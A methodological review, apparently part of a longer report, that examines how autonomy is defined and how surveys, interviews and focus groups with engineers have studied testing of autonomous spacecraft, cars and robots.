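On Sheridan's scale both spacecraft get a 7, because both act first and report afterwards. If ground controllers had to approve each new plan before the replanning spacecraft could act on it, its grade would drop to 5, even with the same planning software. The scale measures how much authority a system has, which can be high even for a very simple program. Two systems with the same grade can therefore be very different to test, since engineers can check every response in a script but not every plan that a planner might produce.

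The SAE levels have the same limitation and are also hard to apply to a vehicle without a driver. A level 4 car that gets into difficulty can bring itself to a safe stop without a driver ready to take over, and both spacecraft do something similar.

Splitting the work into functions helps tell the two spacecraft apart, because people on Earth have to find out what is wrong with the scripted one's camera. But a respondent might take "analysing" to mean noticing that the camera has not responded, which the scripted spacecraft does by itself. It would then get the same high level as the other spacecraft.

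LaVallee's levels depend on where the computer is. If the same planner ran on a computer on Earth and sent its plans to the spacecraft without anyone's approval, it would be at level 4 instead of 5. Location matters when signals take a long time to arrive, but a ground computer can also take over much of the human work. GMV's *Autonomy in Space Systems* makes this point about the European scale for on-board autonomy, arguing that the whole system will perform better only if the ground part also has enough autonomy. The scripted spacecraft is harder to place on LaVallee's scale because it does more than notify people but hardly reasons, so a respondent would have to choose between levels that are far apart.

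Bajwa's table separates the two spacecraft most clearly, with "scripted response to failures" at level 3 and "fault-adaptive vehicle" at level 4. Every level from 5 upwards involves other vehicles, so a spacecraft that travels alone stays at about 4 out of 10 however well it plans. But Frost, who like Bajwa worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, calls much the same ability full autonomy, describing Deep Space One, the probe that carried Remote Agent, as the first flight experiment to show that a fully autonomous spacecraft was feasible.

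NASA's taxonomy lists functions, such as anomaly detection, fault diagnosis, fault response and mission planning, without ranking them in levels. The scripted spacecraft detects an anomaly and responds to it, while the other spacecraft also diagnoses the fault and plans. Respondents to a questionnaire could tick the functions that apply. Their answers would give a better idea of what the testers had to check, though they would not yield a neat average.

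### Asking people what the word means

Song, Engström and Runeson (2021), in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, took the open approach. At Lund University in Sweden, they asked people from industry three questions about the definition:

- How do you interpret the term "autonomous systems"?
- Do you count a pure software system, such as an application that runs on an algorithm with minimal human supervision?
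- How do you tell automation from autonomy?

The question about pure software is less open-ended than the others because it gives an example and can be answered with a simple yes. Song and colleagues included pure software systems because they wanted a concept that was not limited to cars, and they had stock market software in mind.

The participants' definitions and those in the research literature shared a core meaning, that an autonomous system can perform certain tasks in an unstructured environment without human supervision. Song and colleagues concluded from both sources that such a system must also analyse its situation, decide for itself, carry out its plans, and adapt its behaviour by learning from the past.

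The interviewees disagreed about whether autonomy requires learning. Some considered a system autonomous only if it could develop behaviour that nobody had explicitly programmed. Others thought that a system following written rules could have limited autonomy, since it can handle certain situations by itself. Two software architects, whom Song and colleagues interviewed together, accepted rule-based systems as long as they offer "intelligence and autonomy" in handling their tasks. That condition doesn't do much to define autonomy, because it includes the word itself.

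The experts disagreed less about pure software. Participants in both the interviews and the focus group commonly accepted that software alone could qualify as autonomous, even though people think of sensors and machinery first. An architect from the car industry argued that software control units make a physical system autonomous.

Song and colleagues use a broad definition that covers physical and purely digital systems. They refer to the SAE scale and treat the dispute about rules as a question of level. In their view, rule-based systems have some autonomy, and the ability to learn from experience makes full autonomy possible. The SAE scale does not really support this. Its levels describe what the driver has to do, so a car could reach level 5 with software that never changes after it leaves the factory.

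In the 2019 survey, how many components count as fully autonomous depends heavily on whether the definition requires learning. For each of the four functions, respondents rated between 50 and 67 percent of components fully autonomous. Yet machine learning made up only 12 percent of the algorithms, and learning that continues in service made up 3 percent. If full autonomy requires learning, most of those components were not fully autonomous. Under NASA's definition they could be, since a system can achieve its goals independently without learning.

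Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues defined terms in their questionnaire to prevent inconsistent use, while Song and colleagues avoided predefined terms so that participants' own concepts could emerge. Definitions make answers more comparable if respondents read them and set their own views aside. Otherwise, respondents still disagree about what the terms mean, but the researcher can no longer see it.

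### Did autonomy rise between 2006 and 2019?

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues write that autonomy appears to have increased significantly since the survey by LaVallee and others. They call that survey the only earlier one on autonomous systems, although one of them, Schumann, had co-written another in the same year.

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues report that LaVallee and others collected 88 responses about 62 implementations. Level 2, automatic notification, was the most common at 45 percent, or about 28 implementations. Only 3 percent reached level 5 and 8 percent reached level 6, about seven implementations in total. In 2019, respondents graded 50 components. Depending on the function, 50 to 67 percent of the components had full autonomy and only 5 to 12 percent were at the lowest level. Deciding was the function that relied most on people, followed by acting.

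The apparent change in autonomy from rare to normal over 13 years may partly reflect the different scales used in the 2006 and 2019 surveys. A system that monitors a spacecraft's temperature and alerts an engineer would be at level 2 on the 2006 scale, which is low, but on the 2019 grid it could have full autonomy for acquiring information and perhaps for analysing it.

Only the 2019 answers about deciding and acting can be compared with the 2006 levels. On the 2006 scale, the computer decides without a person's approval at level 4 and probably at levels 5 and 6. Levels 5 and 6 together had 11 percent of implementations. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues do not quote the share for level 4, but levels 1, 3 and 4 together must account for the remaining 44 percent. So the computer decided alone in at least 11 percent of implementations and at most 55 percent. In 2019 it had full autonomy over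 decisions in at least 50 percent of components. The 2006 share is unlikely to have been as high as 55 percent, because that would mean nobody reported a manual system or reasoning on the ground under human control. Still, the quoted figures are compatible with anything from a large rise to no rise.

The surveys also differed in which systems they counted. The 2006 scale started at "manual", so it could include systems with no autonomy. In 2019, respondents graded only what they considered autonomous components, and an engineer whose system only sent alerts could enter 0 and skip the questions. Excluding the 28 notification systems from the 2006 results in the same way would raise the share of levels 5 and 6 from 11 percent to about 21 percent (7 of 34).

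The unit being graded also changed from implementations in 2006 to components in 2019. An implementation could be anything from a single component to all the flight and ground systems of a mission. A respondent could have entered Remote Agent as one implementation in 2006 and as three components in 2019 (the planner, the executive and the diagnosis part), which would count one highly autonomous system three times. A component also has a narrower job than a whole mission, so it can more easily do that job without people. The two respondents who described eight components each may have supplied almost a third of the 50 grades.

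Finally, the 2006 survey covered only the space industry, which accounted for 40 percent of respondents in 2019. The published grades are not split by industry, so readers cannot compare the grades for spacecraft alone across the two years.

Frost's chapter provides some independent evidence about the start of the period. Specialists had expected Deep Space One's autonomy to become widespread soon after its flight, but adoption was relatively slow, even though autonomous systems had succeeded on the missions that used them. This is consistent with the low levels of 2006. But the chapter dates from 2011, so it provides no evidence about the eight years before the NASA questionnaire.

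The two surveys are poor evidence that autonomy has risen, although it may well have, since better computers have probably made some difference. A much better test would be to ask space engineers now to grade whole missions on the six levels from 2006, which would add one question to the repeat survey.

### How the definition changes a survey

The definition of autonomy affects who answers a survey. An engineer who maintains a rule-based fault handler and believes that autonomous systems must learn may delete an invitation to a survey on autonomy or report no autonomous components. The share of machine learning in 2019 was 12 percent. Excluding rule-based methods, which made up 35 percent, would have raised it to about 18 percent (12 of the remaining 65), and a definition that required learning would have raised it to 100 percent. The low share is therefore less surprising, because a broad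 definition of autonomy was bound to include a lot of older software.

Including pure software changes the meaning of the answers about severity. The questionnaire's severity classes come from aviation, but some of the 2019 respondents worked in finance, where a faulty trading program can lose a fortune without injuring anyone. A respondent from finance could reasonably place such a failure at either end of the scale. With so many space engineers in the survey, few respondents can have come from finance, but a survey built on the Lund definition might include many.

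Excluding decision aids, as AIAA does, makes autonomy easier to define but can also hide a source of danger. A pilot who follows wrong advice from a computer may crash, just as an aircraft that steers itself wrongly may. A survey about risk should therefore ask about decision aids even if it does not classify them as autonomous.

More autonomy also does not always mean more risk. A level 2 car can be dangerous because it relies on a driver who may stop paying attention, while a fully autonomous component that sorts photographs on a probe is unlikely to hurt anyone. To connect autonomy with risk, researchers need to know both the level of autonomy and the severity of failure for the same piece of software. In the 2019 questionnaire, respondents reported autonomy for each component but severity for the application as a whole, so the results cannot show whether the fully autonomous components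 were the ones whose failure could kill someone.

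## Questionnaires in driving, robotics and formal methods

Other researchers have surveyed car engineers, whom NASA's 2019 survey largely missed, as well as robot developers and users of formal methods. Some asked respondents to rate difficulties, while others asked about remedies or attitudes to the technology. One team also gave its respondents a task and counted how many got it right. All the answers predate 2025, and the earliest, from 2017, come from an industry that was just starting to rely on machine learning.

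### Machine learning in cars, 2017

By 2017, developers of self-driving cars were turning to deep neural networks to recognise what is around the car. These networks learn from huge numbers of example images and can have hundreds of millions of learned parameters. Reading a network's code reveals little about what it will do, but under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, engineers are expected to review source code and measure how much of it their tests run.

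In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) report engineers' views on this problem. They worked on a Swedish research project with Volvo and other companies, and drew on six workshops with people from the industry, a review of 64 papers and a web survey.

The workshops used the example of a camera system that detects animals on the road. The car may hit an animal that the system misses, or brake hard for one that isn't there and be struck from behind. A robust detector avoids both mistakes, even in rain, at dusk or in sun glare. Participants agreed that this requires carefully chosen training images. They also discussed whether a truck maker could reuse images taken from the height of a car.

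They had questions about ISO 26262 that nobody could answer. The standard requires complete test coverage, but they did not know what that means for a neural network. They also asked whether engineers could treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure, for which the standard sets target rates. Their preferred solution was a "safety cage", a separate monitor that checks whether each input resembles the training data. If it does not, the monitor switches control to conventional software, which engineers can verify in the usual way.

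From the papers in their review, Borg and colleagues derived seven kinds of difficulty:

- state-space explosion (there are too many possible inputs to test)
- robustness (the system must work despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions)
- systems engineering (learned and conventional components must work together)
- transparency (nobody can see why the system behaves as it does)
- requirements specification (someone must state what the system should learn to do)
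- test specification (tests are hard to design, for instance when the output varies)
- adversarial attacks (someone may craft inputs to mislead the system)

They also sorted the proposed solutions into five kinds: formal methods, control theory, probabilistic methods, test case design and guidelines for the work process.

The web survey ran in July and August 2017. Borg and colleagues invited the project's wider network and advertised in LinkedIn groups on safety-critical systems. Of the 49 people who answered, 20 worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace, with smaller numbers from railways, the process industry and government or the military. Most worked in Europe. Seventeen were system architects, the most common role.

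Twenty-nine respondents agreed that their organisation regarded the verification and validation of machine learning as particularly challenging, 20 of them strongly, but only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared for it. Robustness was the highest-rated difficulty, and 29 respondents called it "extremely important", the highest rating on a five-point scale. The median rating for each of the other six difficulties was "moderately important", the next rating down. Simulated test cases were the most popular solution, with 18 respondents calling them extremely promising and 12 moderately promising, and probabilistic methods were the least popular.

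### Why robustness came first

These respondents knew safety-critical systems well but machine learning much less well. None considered themselves an expert in it, 25 had only a basic awareness, and eight had no knowledge of it. This probably affected the ranking, because people who rated their knowledge higher also tended to give higher ratings to transparency (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match) and state-space explosion (0.54). Machine learning specialists might have rated these two difficulties much closer to robustness.

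The number of respondents who gave no rating also varied by difficulty, from seven for robustness to twelve for state-space explosion. Excluding the seven who did not rate robustness raises the share who called it extremely important from 59 to 69 percent.

"Robustness" has a formal definition, but in the workshops it typically came to mean "something you can trust". Anyone who reads it that way will call it extremely important, whatever they think of neural networks. Borg and colleagues recommend studying what engineers mean by the word.

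Participants in both the survey and the workshops put robustness first, but the two results were not independent. Some of the people invited to the survey had probably attended the later workshops, where the researchers presented the findings of their review.

Borg and colleagues conclude that academics have concentrated on formal methods, control theory and probabilistic methods, while practitioners see more promise in simulated test cases. The ratings support this only weakly. Formal methods, control theory and simulated test cases all had the same median rating, "moderately promising", and simulation stood out because its most common rating was the top mark. The category's label also changed from "test case design" in the review, where it included search algorithms that generate difficult situations automatically, to "simulated test cases" in the survey results. An engineer who uses a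 simulator every day could rate simulated test cases highly without having an opinion on the methods in the papers.

Borg and colleagues told respondents that most of the solutions in the literature addressed transparency, followed by state-space explosion. Of the 16 who commented in their own words, eight said this did not match their expectations and seven said it did. One architect from the car industry doubted that state-space explosion would be the main problem, because any self-driving car would have to stay within "guard rails".

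At that time, the safety case for every self-driving feature on the market relied on a human driver who could take over. The respondents were therefore largely judging a technology whose safety their industry had not yet had to justify without a human driver.

### Testing robots in the field

Robot developers seem less enthusiastic about simulation. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which developers preferred real-world experiments because simulators did not imitate the physical world well enough. This may still be consistent with the 2017 survey. A car maker cannot stage dangerous situations on a public road, so it needs even an imperfect simulator, whereas developers can often test a small robot in a building at little risk.

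Caldas and colleagues wrote 20 guidelines for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework that connects the parts of a robot's software. Eight are for developers and twelve for quality assurance teams. The guidelines cover tests that use information from the real world, and runtime verification, in which a monitor checks a running system against formally stated properties. Caldas and colleagues advise developers to provide a way of logging internal events, because testers may not have access to the system itself. The researchers also recommend a way of injecting faults to test how the robot responds.

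The researchers then asked robotics experts to rate how useful, clear and applicable each guideline was. They used two questionnaires, one for each audience, between 29 November 2023 and 5 January 2024. They collected 306 contacts from papers and 772 from code repositories, invited 67 other experts, and advertised on the ROS forum and social media. They received 55 responses. According to Caldas and colleagues, the responses confirmed that the guidelines were relevant and helped improve them.

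These ratings support the guidelines less than they seem to, because the researchers took many of the addresses from the same papers and repositories they had used to write the guidelines. Some respondents may have been rating advice based on their own work. Even an impartial expert who calls a guideline useful is making a prediction, and testing it would require comparing the faults found by teams that follow the guideline with those found by teams that do not.

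A few experienced people tried out the questionnaire first. They found the term "field-based testing" unclear, thought the wording too academic and objected that some of the guidelines were not guidelines. The researchers revised the questionnaire before sending it out. Without the trial, low ratings for clarity or usefulness might simply have reflected the jargon.

### Formal verification at Bosch

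NASA's 2019 survey left open why so few teams used model checkers. A study at Bosch, a German automotive supplier, offers some reasons. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 of the company's automotive engineers. They recruited participants through internal mailing lists and referrals from respondents, accepting at most four people per project. All had some experience of formal methods, with eleven rating themselves experts and eight novices.

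The study was about inconsistent specifications. Engineers usually divide a requirement for a whole system into requirements for its components, but meeting those may not be enough to meet the original requirement. Suppose an airbag must fire within 30 milliseconds of a crash, and the sensor unit and the controller are each allowed 20 milliseconds. Both components can meet their own requirements while the airbag fires too late. A model checker can find such conflicts automatically and print a counterexample, a step-by-step list of system states that leads to the violation. The engineer then has to work out which requirement is at fault.

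Thirty of the 41 engineers found it hard to identify inconsistent specifications, and 30 of the 39 who had an opinion found it hard to understand what caused the inconsistency. Eighteen found formal notation hard and 14 found it easy. Even among the self-rated experts, five found it hard and three found it easy. In their comments, engineers complained that models and requirements were often incomplete, the tools were complicated and the results were difficult to interpret.

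Model checking was still the method they used most often to find inconsistencies. Eighteen mentioned it, and ten mentioned manual review. The researchers had looked for people who knew formal methods, so this doesn't mean that model checking is common in the car industry.

Most respondents were optimistic. Thirty-five of the 41 thought formal verification would at least "probably" make systems safer, and 34 thought formal methods were at least "probably" usable in real development. These totals are harder to interpret because of the answer scale, which ran "definitely", "very probably", "probably", "neither probably nor possibly", "possibly", "probably not" and "definitely not". Kaleeswaran and colleagues count "possibly" as a negative answer, but many people would use it as a cautious yes. Counting it as a yes would raise the first total from 35 to 39.

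Larger surveys of formal methods have also found people willing to use them. Kaleeswaran and colleagues summarise a 2020 survey by Gleirscher and Marmsoler, whose 216 participants were inclined to use formal methods if they had enough training and tool support. This conditional willingness is hard to interpret, because people may find other reasons to hold back once they have both. Another 130 people answered the *2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, which covered past and present use in research, industry and education as well as future prospects.

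### What the Bosch engineers said and what they could do

Kaleeswaran and colleagues also tested how well 13 engineers who knew formal methods understood a model checker's results. The test had two rounds, held within fifteen days of each other. In the first, the engineers saw the raw output for a simple airbag system. In the second, they saw the results for a more complicated system, the electronic power steering of a real Bosch product, with an explanation generated by the researchers' own tool. The tool presents the conflicting requirements in nearly ordinary English, lists the components they belong to and marks the state in which the system goes wrong.

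In each round, the engineers had to pick out the inconsistent components and specifications, explain the inconsistency and suggest a fix. They also said how well they thought they understood the results.

| Number of engineers, out of 13 | Raw output | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thought they had understood these results | 6 | 12 |
| Agreed that such results let them understand inconsistencies | 9 | 13 |
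| Identified both inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Identified at least some of them and correctly explained the cause | 4 | 11 |

Nine engineers agreed that the raw output let them understand the inconsistencies, but only four identified all the inconsistent specifications from it. At least five of the nine therefore missed at least one, even though the researchers had highlighted the relevant part of the output, which a model checker does not do. All 13 agreed that the explanation let them understand the inconsistencies, but four still missed part of the answer. The published results do not link each person's opinion to their score, so they do not show whether the experts or the novices were more overconfident.

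The engineers were probably right that the explanation helped, since they did better with it on a harder system. But they had some practice by then, and no control group saw raw output twice, so it is unclear how much the explanation itself helped. They also knew the researchers had built the tool, which may have made their opinions more favorable, although they answered anonymously.

The answers also depended on how specific the questions were. Six engineers thought they had understood the particular output in front of them, but nine agreed with the more general statement about such results. The first figure was closer to the actual scores. Similarly, ten of the 12 who answered thought the tool was usable in real-world development, but only four of nine would consider it for their own project. Most of the doubters said it did not fit well with their existing tools and processes. General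 questions about whether formal methods are usable, like those in the larger surveys, may therefore make adoption look more likely than it is.

Thirteen volunteers from one company are too few to show how much engineers in general overestimate their understanding. But the other questionnaires in this section did not compare respondents' opinions with their performance on a task, so they cannot show whether their respondents judged their own understanding more accurately.

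### Experts and the public on self-driving vehicles

Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, compared experts with the general public. In December 2021 and January 2022, they gave people involved or interested in self-driving vehicles a shorter version of their questionnaire for the public in the United Kingdom and the United States. They invited some by email and reached others through two Reddit groups. Of the 113 people who started, 80 completed the main questions and 73 answered all those on self-driving vehicles. The researchers call the 80 "experts" but acknowledge using the word loosely. Thirty-seven were involved in developing the technology, while about a quarter were only interested observers. Almost 90 percent were men.

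The experts were far more enthusiastic than the public. Seventy-one percent said the technology should definitely be developed, compared with 23 percent of the British public and 29 percent of the American public. Sixty-eight percent would be comfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 24 percent of the British and 28 percent of the American respondents. Thirty-one percent thought a lack of human common sense would limit how well the vehicles drive, compared with 60 percent of the British and 53 percent of the American respondents.

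Tennant and colleagues provide some evidence that experts' trust in self-driving vehicles may not come from understanding the technology. They measured optimism about technology in general on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts averaged 3.66, compared with 2.34 for the British public and 2.85 for the American public. The most optimistic tenth of men in the public surveys scored about the same as the experts, at 3.68 in the UK and 3.81 in the US, and gave similar answers to the main questions about self-driving vehicles, though most of them had presumably never worked on one. The experts may therefore be enthusiastic because the work attracts people who are already optimistic about technology, although some may also have become optimistic because of what they learned there.

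They were more cautious about particular issues. Only 53 percent trusted the companies to make sure the vehicles were safe. Seventy-seven percent rejected the idea that technology companies should regulate the vehicles, compared with 30 percent of the British public and 25 percent of the American public. Forty-two percent expected the vehicles to struggle with the varied behaviour of pedestrians crossing the road, while 36 percent expected them to cope well.

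The experts also tended to accept a lower standard of safety than members of the public, who most often wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than the safest human driver. Expertise is of limited help in setting this standard, because an engineer may know better than a pedestrian what level of safety is achievable, but not how much risk the pedestrian ought to accept.

### Comparing the difficulties

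The table shows each group's top-ranked difficulty, or the closest equivalent where the researchers did not ask for a ranking.

| Group | Greatest difficulty | What respondents could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers of safety-critical systems (Borg and colleagues) | Robustness, "extremely important" to 29 of 49 | Ratings of seven difficulties taken from research papers |
| Bosch engineers (Kaleeswaran and colleagues) | Checking that components' requirements are consistent, hard for 24 of the 30 with an opinion | Ratings of tasks involving formal notation and specifications, with room for comments |
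| Robot developers (Caldas and colleagues) | No ranking, but earlier research names robustness, slow and costly quality assurance, and the design of robots that adapt | Ratings of guidelines, with room for comments |
| Experts on self-driving vehicles (Tennant and colleagues) | No ranking, but 42 percent expected trouble with pedestrians' varied behaviour | A choice between opposing statements |

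Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the answer options. Respondents to NASA's 2019 questionnaire rated system complexity as their greatest difficulty, but they had no option called robustness, and Borg and colleagues did not offer complexity. NASA's respondents rated an uncertain environment second. This is close to what participants in the Swedish workshops meant by robustness when they discussed rain and glare, so the two groups may have had much the same problem in mind.

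The Bosch engineers could not choose complexity either, because the researchers asked only about notation and specifications. But thirteen of them wrote in their comments that how hard it is to find an inconsistency depends on the kind of specification and on how complex the specification and the system are. This is better evidence that complexity matters to them than a high rating would have been, because nobody had suggested complexity to them.

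The scales also differed. Borg and colleagues asked how important each problem was, while the NASA and Bosch researchers asked how difficult it was. An engineer may consider a problem extremely important and still think existing tools handle it well.

Even within the Bosch survey, the top difficulty depends on how people with no opinion are counted. Among those who gave a rating, 80 percent found it hard to check that requirements were consistent, more than for any other task. But 11 of the 41 respondents had no opinion on it, and as a share of all 41 the figure falls to 59 percent, below the 73 percent who found it hard to identify inconsistent specifications.

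## Interviews, focus groups and expert workshops

Interviewers look for unprompted answers like the Bosch engineers' comments on complexity. They can ask follow-up questions to find out how a difficulty arises, which a rating on a five-point scale does not show. But they then have to interpret hours of talk. In a workshop, the experts do more of the interpreting themselves.

### The Lund study, step by step

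Song and colleagues at Lund University were mainly interested in testing autonomous systems, but they also asked people what the term "autonomous systems" means. They searched five research databases for "testing of autonomous systems", followed up the references in the papers they found, and ended with 45 papers. They then held a focus group with eight people in April 2020 and finally interviewed five others.

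The focus group participants responded to an invitation sent to a network of testers in southern Sweden. They met on Zoom because of the pandemic and spent about 30 minutes on each of three questions: what an autonomous system is, what makes testing one difficult, and which methods people use or propose. For each question, participants first talked in groups of two or three and wrote their answers on a shared online board. A moderator then led the whole group in discussing the answers. Starting in small groups gives quieter people a chance to record a point before the most confident speakers take over.

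Six of the eight participants held research posts, and three of those six also did engineering work, though the researchers call the participants industry practitioners. One participant was a professor of artificial intelligence, and none worked in the car industry.

For the interviews, the researchers approached people in their own network who had worked with autonomous systems. Five accepted: a doctoral candidate and a solution architect from the car industry, and two software architects and a manager from manufacturing. The researchers interviewed the two software architects together, as *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) also did with some participants. Two people interviewed together can remind each other of details, but each also hears the other's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had been interviewed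 separately.

Each interview lasted 45 or 60 minutes and followed a script of eight questions, which the researchers derived from the papers and the focus group. After the questions about background and definitions, the interviewers asked what difficulties interviewees had perceived in testing autonomous systems, which techniques they had used and what good practice they would suggest. The question about difficulties did not suggest any answers, so the literature probably influenced the choice of topics more than it influenced the replies. But an interviewer who has just read 45 papers can easily steer the follow-up questions towards their contents.

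### Coding one statement

The researchers recorded the interviews on video, transcribed them and highlighted the passages relevant to their questions. They then used thematic coding, giving each passage a short label, called a code, and grouping the codes into themes.

For example, the solution architect said that "the industry is not prepared yet to address these issues into standards". A coder might give this the code "industry not ready to write standards". A remark that nobody has agreed when a test counts as passed might get the code "no agreed pass criteria". Both codes concern missing rules, so the coder could group them under the theme "missing standards and guidelines". The theme comes from the study, but the two codes are illustrations.

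Another coder might just as reasonably take the architect's sentence to be about a lack of knowledge, because the architect blames an unprepared industry as well as a missing document. The sentence would then support a theme such as education and research, which the manufacturing manager said the industry needed more of. At Lund, the first author did the main coding and the other two reviewed it. This is a weaker check than having two people code the same transcript separately, because a reviewer sees the first person's codes before forming an opinion.

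The researchers drew 84 codes from the papers, 37 from the focus group and 62 from the interviews. They organised each set into a model and then merged the three models, keeping codes specific to one source and combining those with similar meanings. A difficulty that one interviewee mentioned can therefore appear beside one that a dozen papers discuss, and the published themes do not include counts to distinguish them.

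Readers also hear some participants much more than others. Five of the seven quotations from interviewees in the paper come from the solution architect.

### Four groups of difficulty

Song and colleagues sorted the difficulties of testing into four groups. The first is the unpredictable environment. A satellite, for example, has to respond to every risk in space for years, and nobody can go up and intervene. Interviewees argued that millions of kilometres of test driving could show statistically that a car is safe. But this would be too expensive and take too long, and it could still miss rare situations.

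The second group concerns the complexity of the system and of the situations it meets. After a crash or a near miss, engineers struggle to record and reproduce everything that was going on, so they may never find out which object or event led to the failure, and they cannot easily check whether a repair works.

The third is access to data. Collecting, labelling and checking data is expensive, and some of it belongs to other companies. One interviewee described struggling over who owned the data when organisations needed it from each other. One such account is enough to show that this happens. A later study, *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), focused on this problem and interviewed people from different companies that were developing fully autonomous vehicles.

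The last group of problems comes from missing standards and guidelines. Testers did not know how to word requirements, what result should count as a pass, or how to repeat earlier tests when the software changed during testing.

The first two groups largely match the reasons in the Airbus review, which the Lund researchers read. Data and standards are more interesting because neither NASA's 2019 questionnaire nor the survey by Borg and colleagues included them among the difficulties respondents could rate.

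### Interviews with car engineers

The largest of the interview studies, *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (Knauss, Schröder et al., 2017), reports the views of 26 people on testing cars at SAE levels 3 to 5. Eleven took part in four focus groups in Sweden in 2015, and 15 gave interviews in 2016. The participants came from five countries, but 23 of them were from Sweden or Germany. Only one of the six people the researchers approached in the United States took part.

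The researchers took notes instead of recording because many of the people they invited worried about revealing sensitive information. A note-taker decides what to keep before the data are coded, and nobody can check the notes against a recording later. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by taking turns at note-taking. They split their notes into more than 1,000 short statements and sorted these into 13 challenges.

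Simulation was the most common test method. A simulator can recreate traffic that is too complicated for a proving ground and run many tests in parallel, day and night. But participants lacked accurate sensor models and did not know whether authorities would accept simulated tests for certification.

Another challenge was testing the handover between car and driver. To find out whether a driver can take over on request, testers have to put people into a car that may behave unexpectedly. Participants also raised a problem with cars that learn in service. Such a car might learn from a failed test and pass the next time, but only because it recognises the test track. It could still fail in a slightly different place.

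*Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 experts, ten from industry and three from research institutes. The interviews focused on level 4 cars and on how testers set up and run tests. One researcher, who worked at Volkswagen, conducted, transcribed and coded all the interviews.

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent interviews, with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. Qunying Song, who led the Lund study, has since moved to University College London. Seven of the practitioners were people the researchers knew or had met through earlier projects with industry. The researchers also posted calls on LinkedIn and X and asked interviewees to recommend others, but found no participants either way.

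This study is more about how companies decide whether they have tested enough. Eight of the nine described testing software first in simulation, then with real hardware and then in a complete vehicle. Each step provides evidence that the others cannot. One researcher at a car maker explained that a software simulation may be enough to check some functions but will not reveal hardware failures or delays. A tester at a service provider said that a vehicle test takes a lot of preparation, because someone has to fit cameras, positioning equipment and devices that record the car's internal signals.

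Song and colleagues identified four limits on confidence in test results. Testers may have chosen the wrong scenarios, their simulations may differ from real driving, they may be unable to run a test properly or see what happened inside the system, and they may not know when the evidence is sufficient for release.

| Study | Participants | Record | Who coded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knauss and colleagues | 26, in four focus groups and 15 interviews | Written notes | One researcher; a second coded a fifth of the statements | 13 challenges |
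| Song and colleagues (Lund) | 13, in one focus group and four interviews | Video | Mainly one researcher; two others reviewed | Four groups of difficulty |
| Beringhoff and colleagues | 13, in individual interviews | Recordings and transcripts | One researcher | 31 challenges |
| Song and colleagues (nine companies) | 9, in individual interviews | Recordings and transcripts that participants could correct | Not stated | Four limits on confidence |

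The number of difficulties depends greatly on how finely the researchers divide them. Beringhoff and colleagues say that 26 of their 31 challenges do not appear in the Knauss or Lund studies, and that only the complexity of scenarios appears in all three. The real overlap is larger than they suggest, because they list a lack of test automation as new when test automation was already one of the 13 challenges that Knauss and colleagues had found. Measuring the overlap would require deciding which differences in wording matter.

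### A car that avoids its own test

Beringhoff and colleagues report that 11 of their 13 experts described trouble creating the situation they wanted to test, which is a good argument for asking open questions.

Suppose a tester wants to know how a car reacts when another vehicle cuts in very closely. With an ordinary car, the test driver controls the speed and can keep the gap as small as the test requires. An autonomous car controls its own speed, so it may detect the approaching vehicle and slow down, preventing the close encounter. The tester then has to control the surrounding vehicles more precisely, while the car under test may react differently each time. Testers who don't notice that the encounter never happened may mistake the absence of a collision for a pass.

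The NASA questionnaire did not include this problem in its list of difficulties, and the nearest item in the survey by Borg and colleagues was test specification, which is much broader. Beringhoff and colleagues found the problem in a 2016 article by Koopman and Wagner, so it was not completely new, but they found very little on how to solve it. Engineers who run tests brought it up repeatedly, though the questionnaire writers apparently did not think to list it.

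Eleven out of 13 is a high proportion, but the researchers chose people for their experience and publications and asked them specifically about running tests on highly automated cars. An engineer who verifies a spacecraft's planner may never have encountered the problem. Finding out how common it is would require a questionnaire, which could base its question and wording on the interviews.

One expert told Beringhoff and colleagues in an interview that the biggest challenge was converting tested scenarios into mileage. Accident statistics are given in crashes per kilometre, while a scenario test produces a list of situations that the car handled. A company whose car has passed 10,000 scenarios cannot say how many kilometres of safe driving they equal. The researchers looked for publications that address this problem and found none.

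### How many interviews are enough?

Interviewers often stop when they no longer hear new themes, a point they call saturation. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an interview study in the car industry, few new themes emerged after about eight interviews. The researchers cite earlier work in which saturation often came after six to twelve interviews in similar organisations.

Interviewers will find most common difficulties quickly but may stop before they hear of a rare one. Suppose 30 percent of engineers have met a certain difficulty and would mention it if asked. The chance that none of eight randomly chosen engineers mentions it is 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent. If only 5 percent have met the difficulty and would mention it, the chance of missing it is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. Even with 26 participants, it is about 26 percent. Missing a rare difficulty matters for safety-critical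 software because that difficulty may lead to the worst accident.

Real interviewees are not a random sample, which can make the problem worse. People with similar jobs tend to know similar things, so an interviewer who talks to only one such group may reach saturation early.

Knauss and colleagues argue that more participants would hardly have changed their results. After the focus groups and six interviews, at least three participants had agreed on each of the 13 challenges, and by the end at least seven had. This is good evidence that the participants shared these concerns but weaker evidence that the list was complete. When a second researcher coded the first five interviews, he found all 13 challenges and two further topics. To the researchers' surprise, no participant discussed security, although tampering with a car's software could cause a crash.

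Security was also the property that respondents to NASA's 2019 questionnaire checked least often. People who test whether a car drives correctly may see protecting it from attacks as another department's job. An interviewer who wants to know about security has to ask about it or invite someone from the department responsible for it.

### Workshops and working groups

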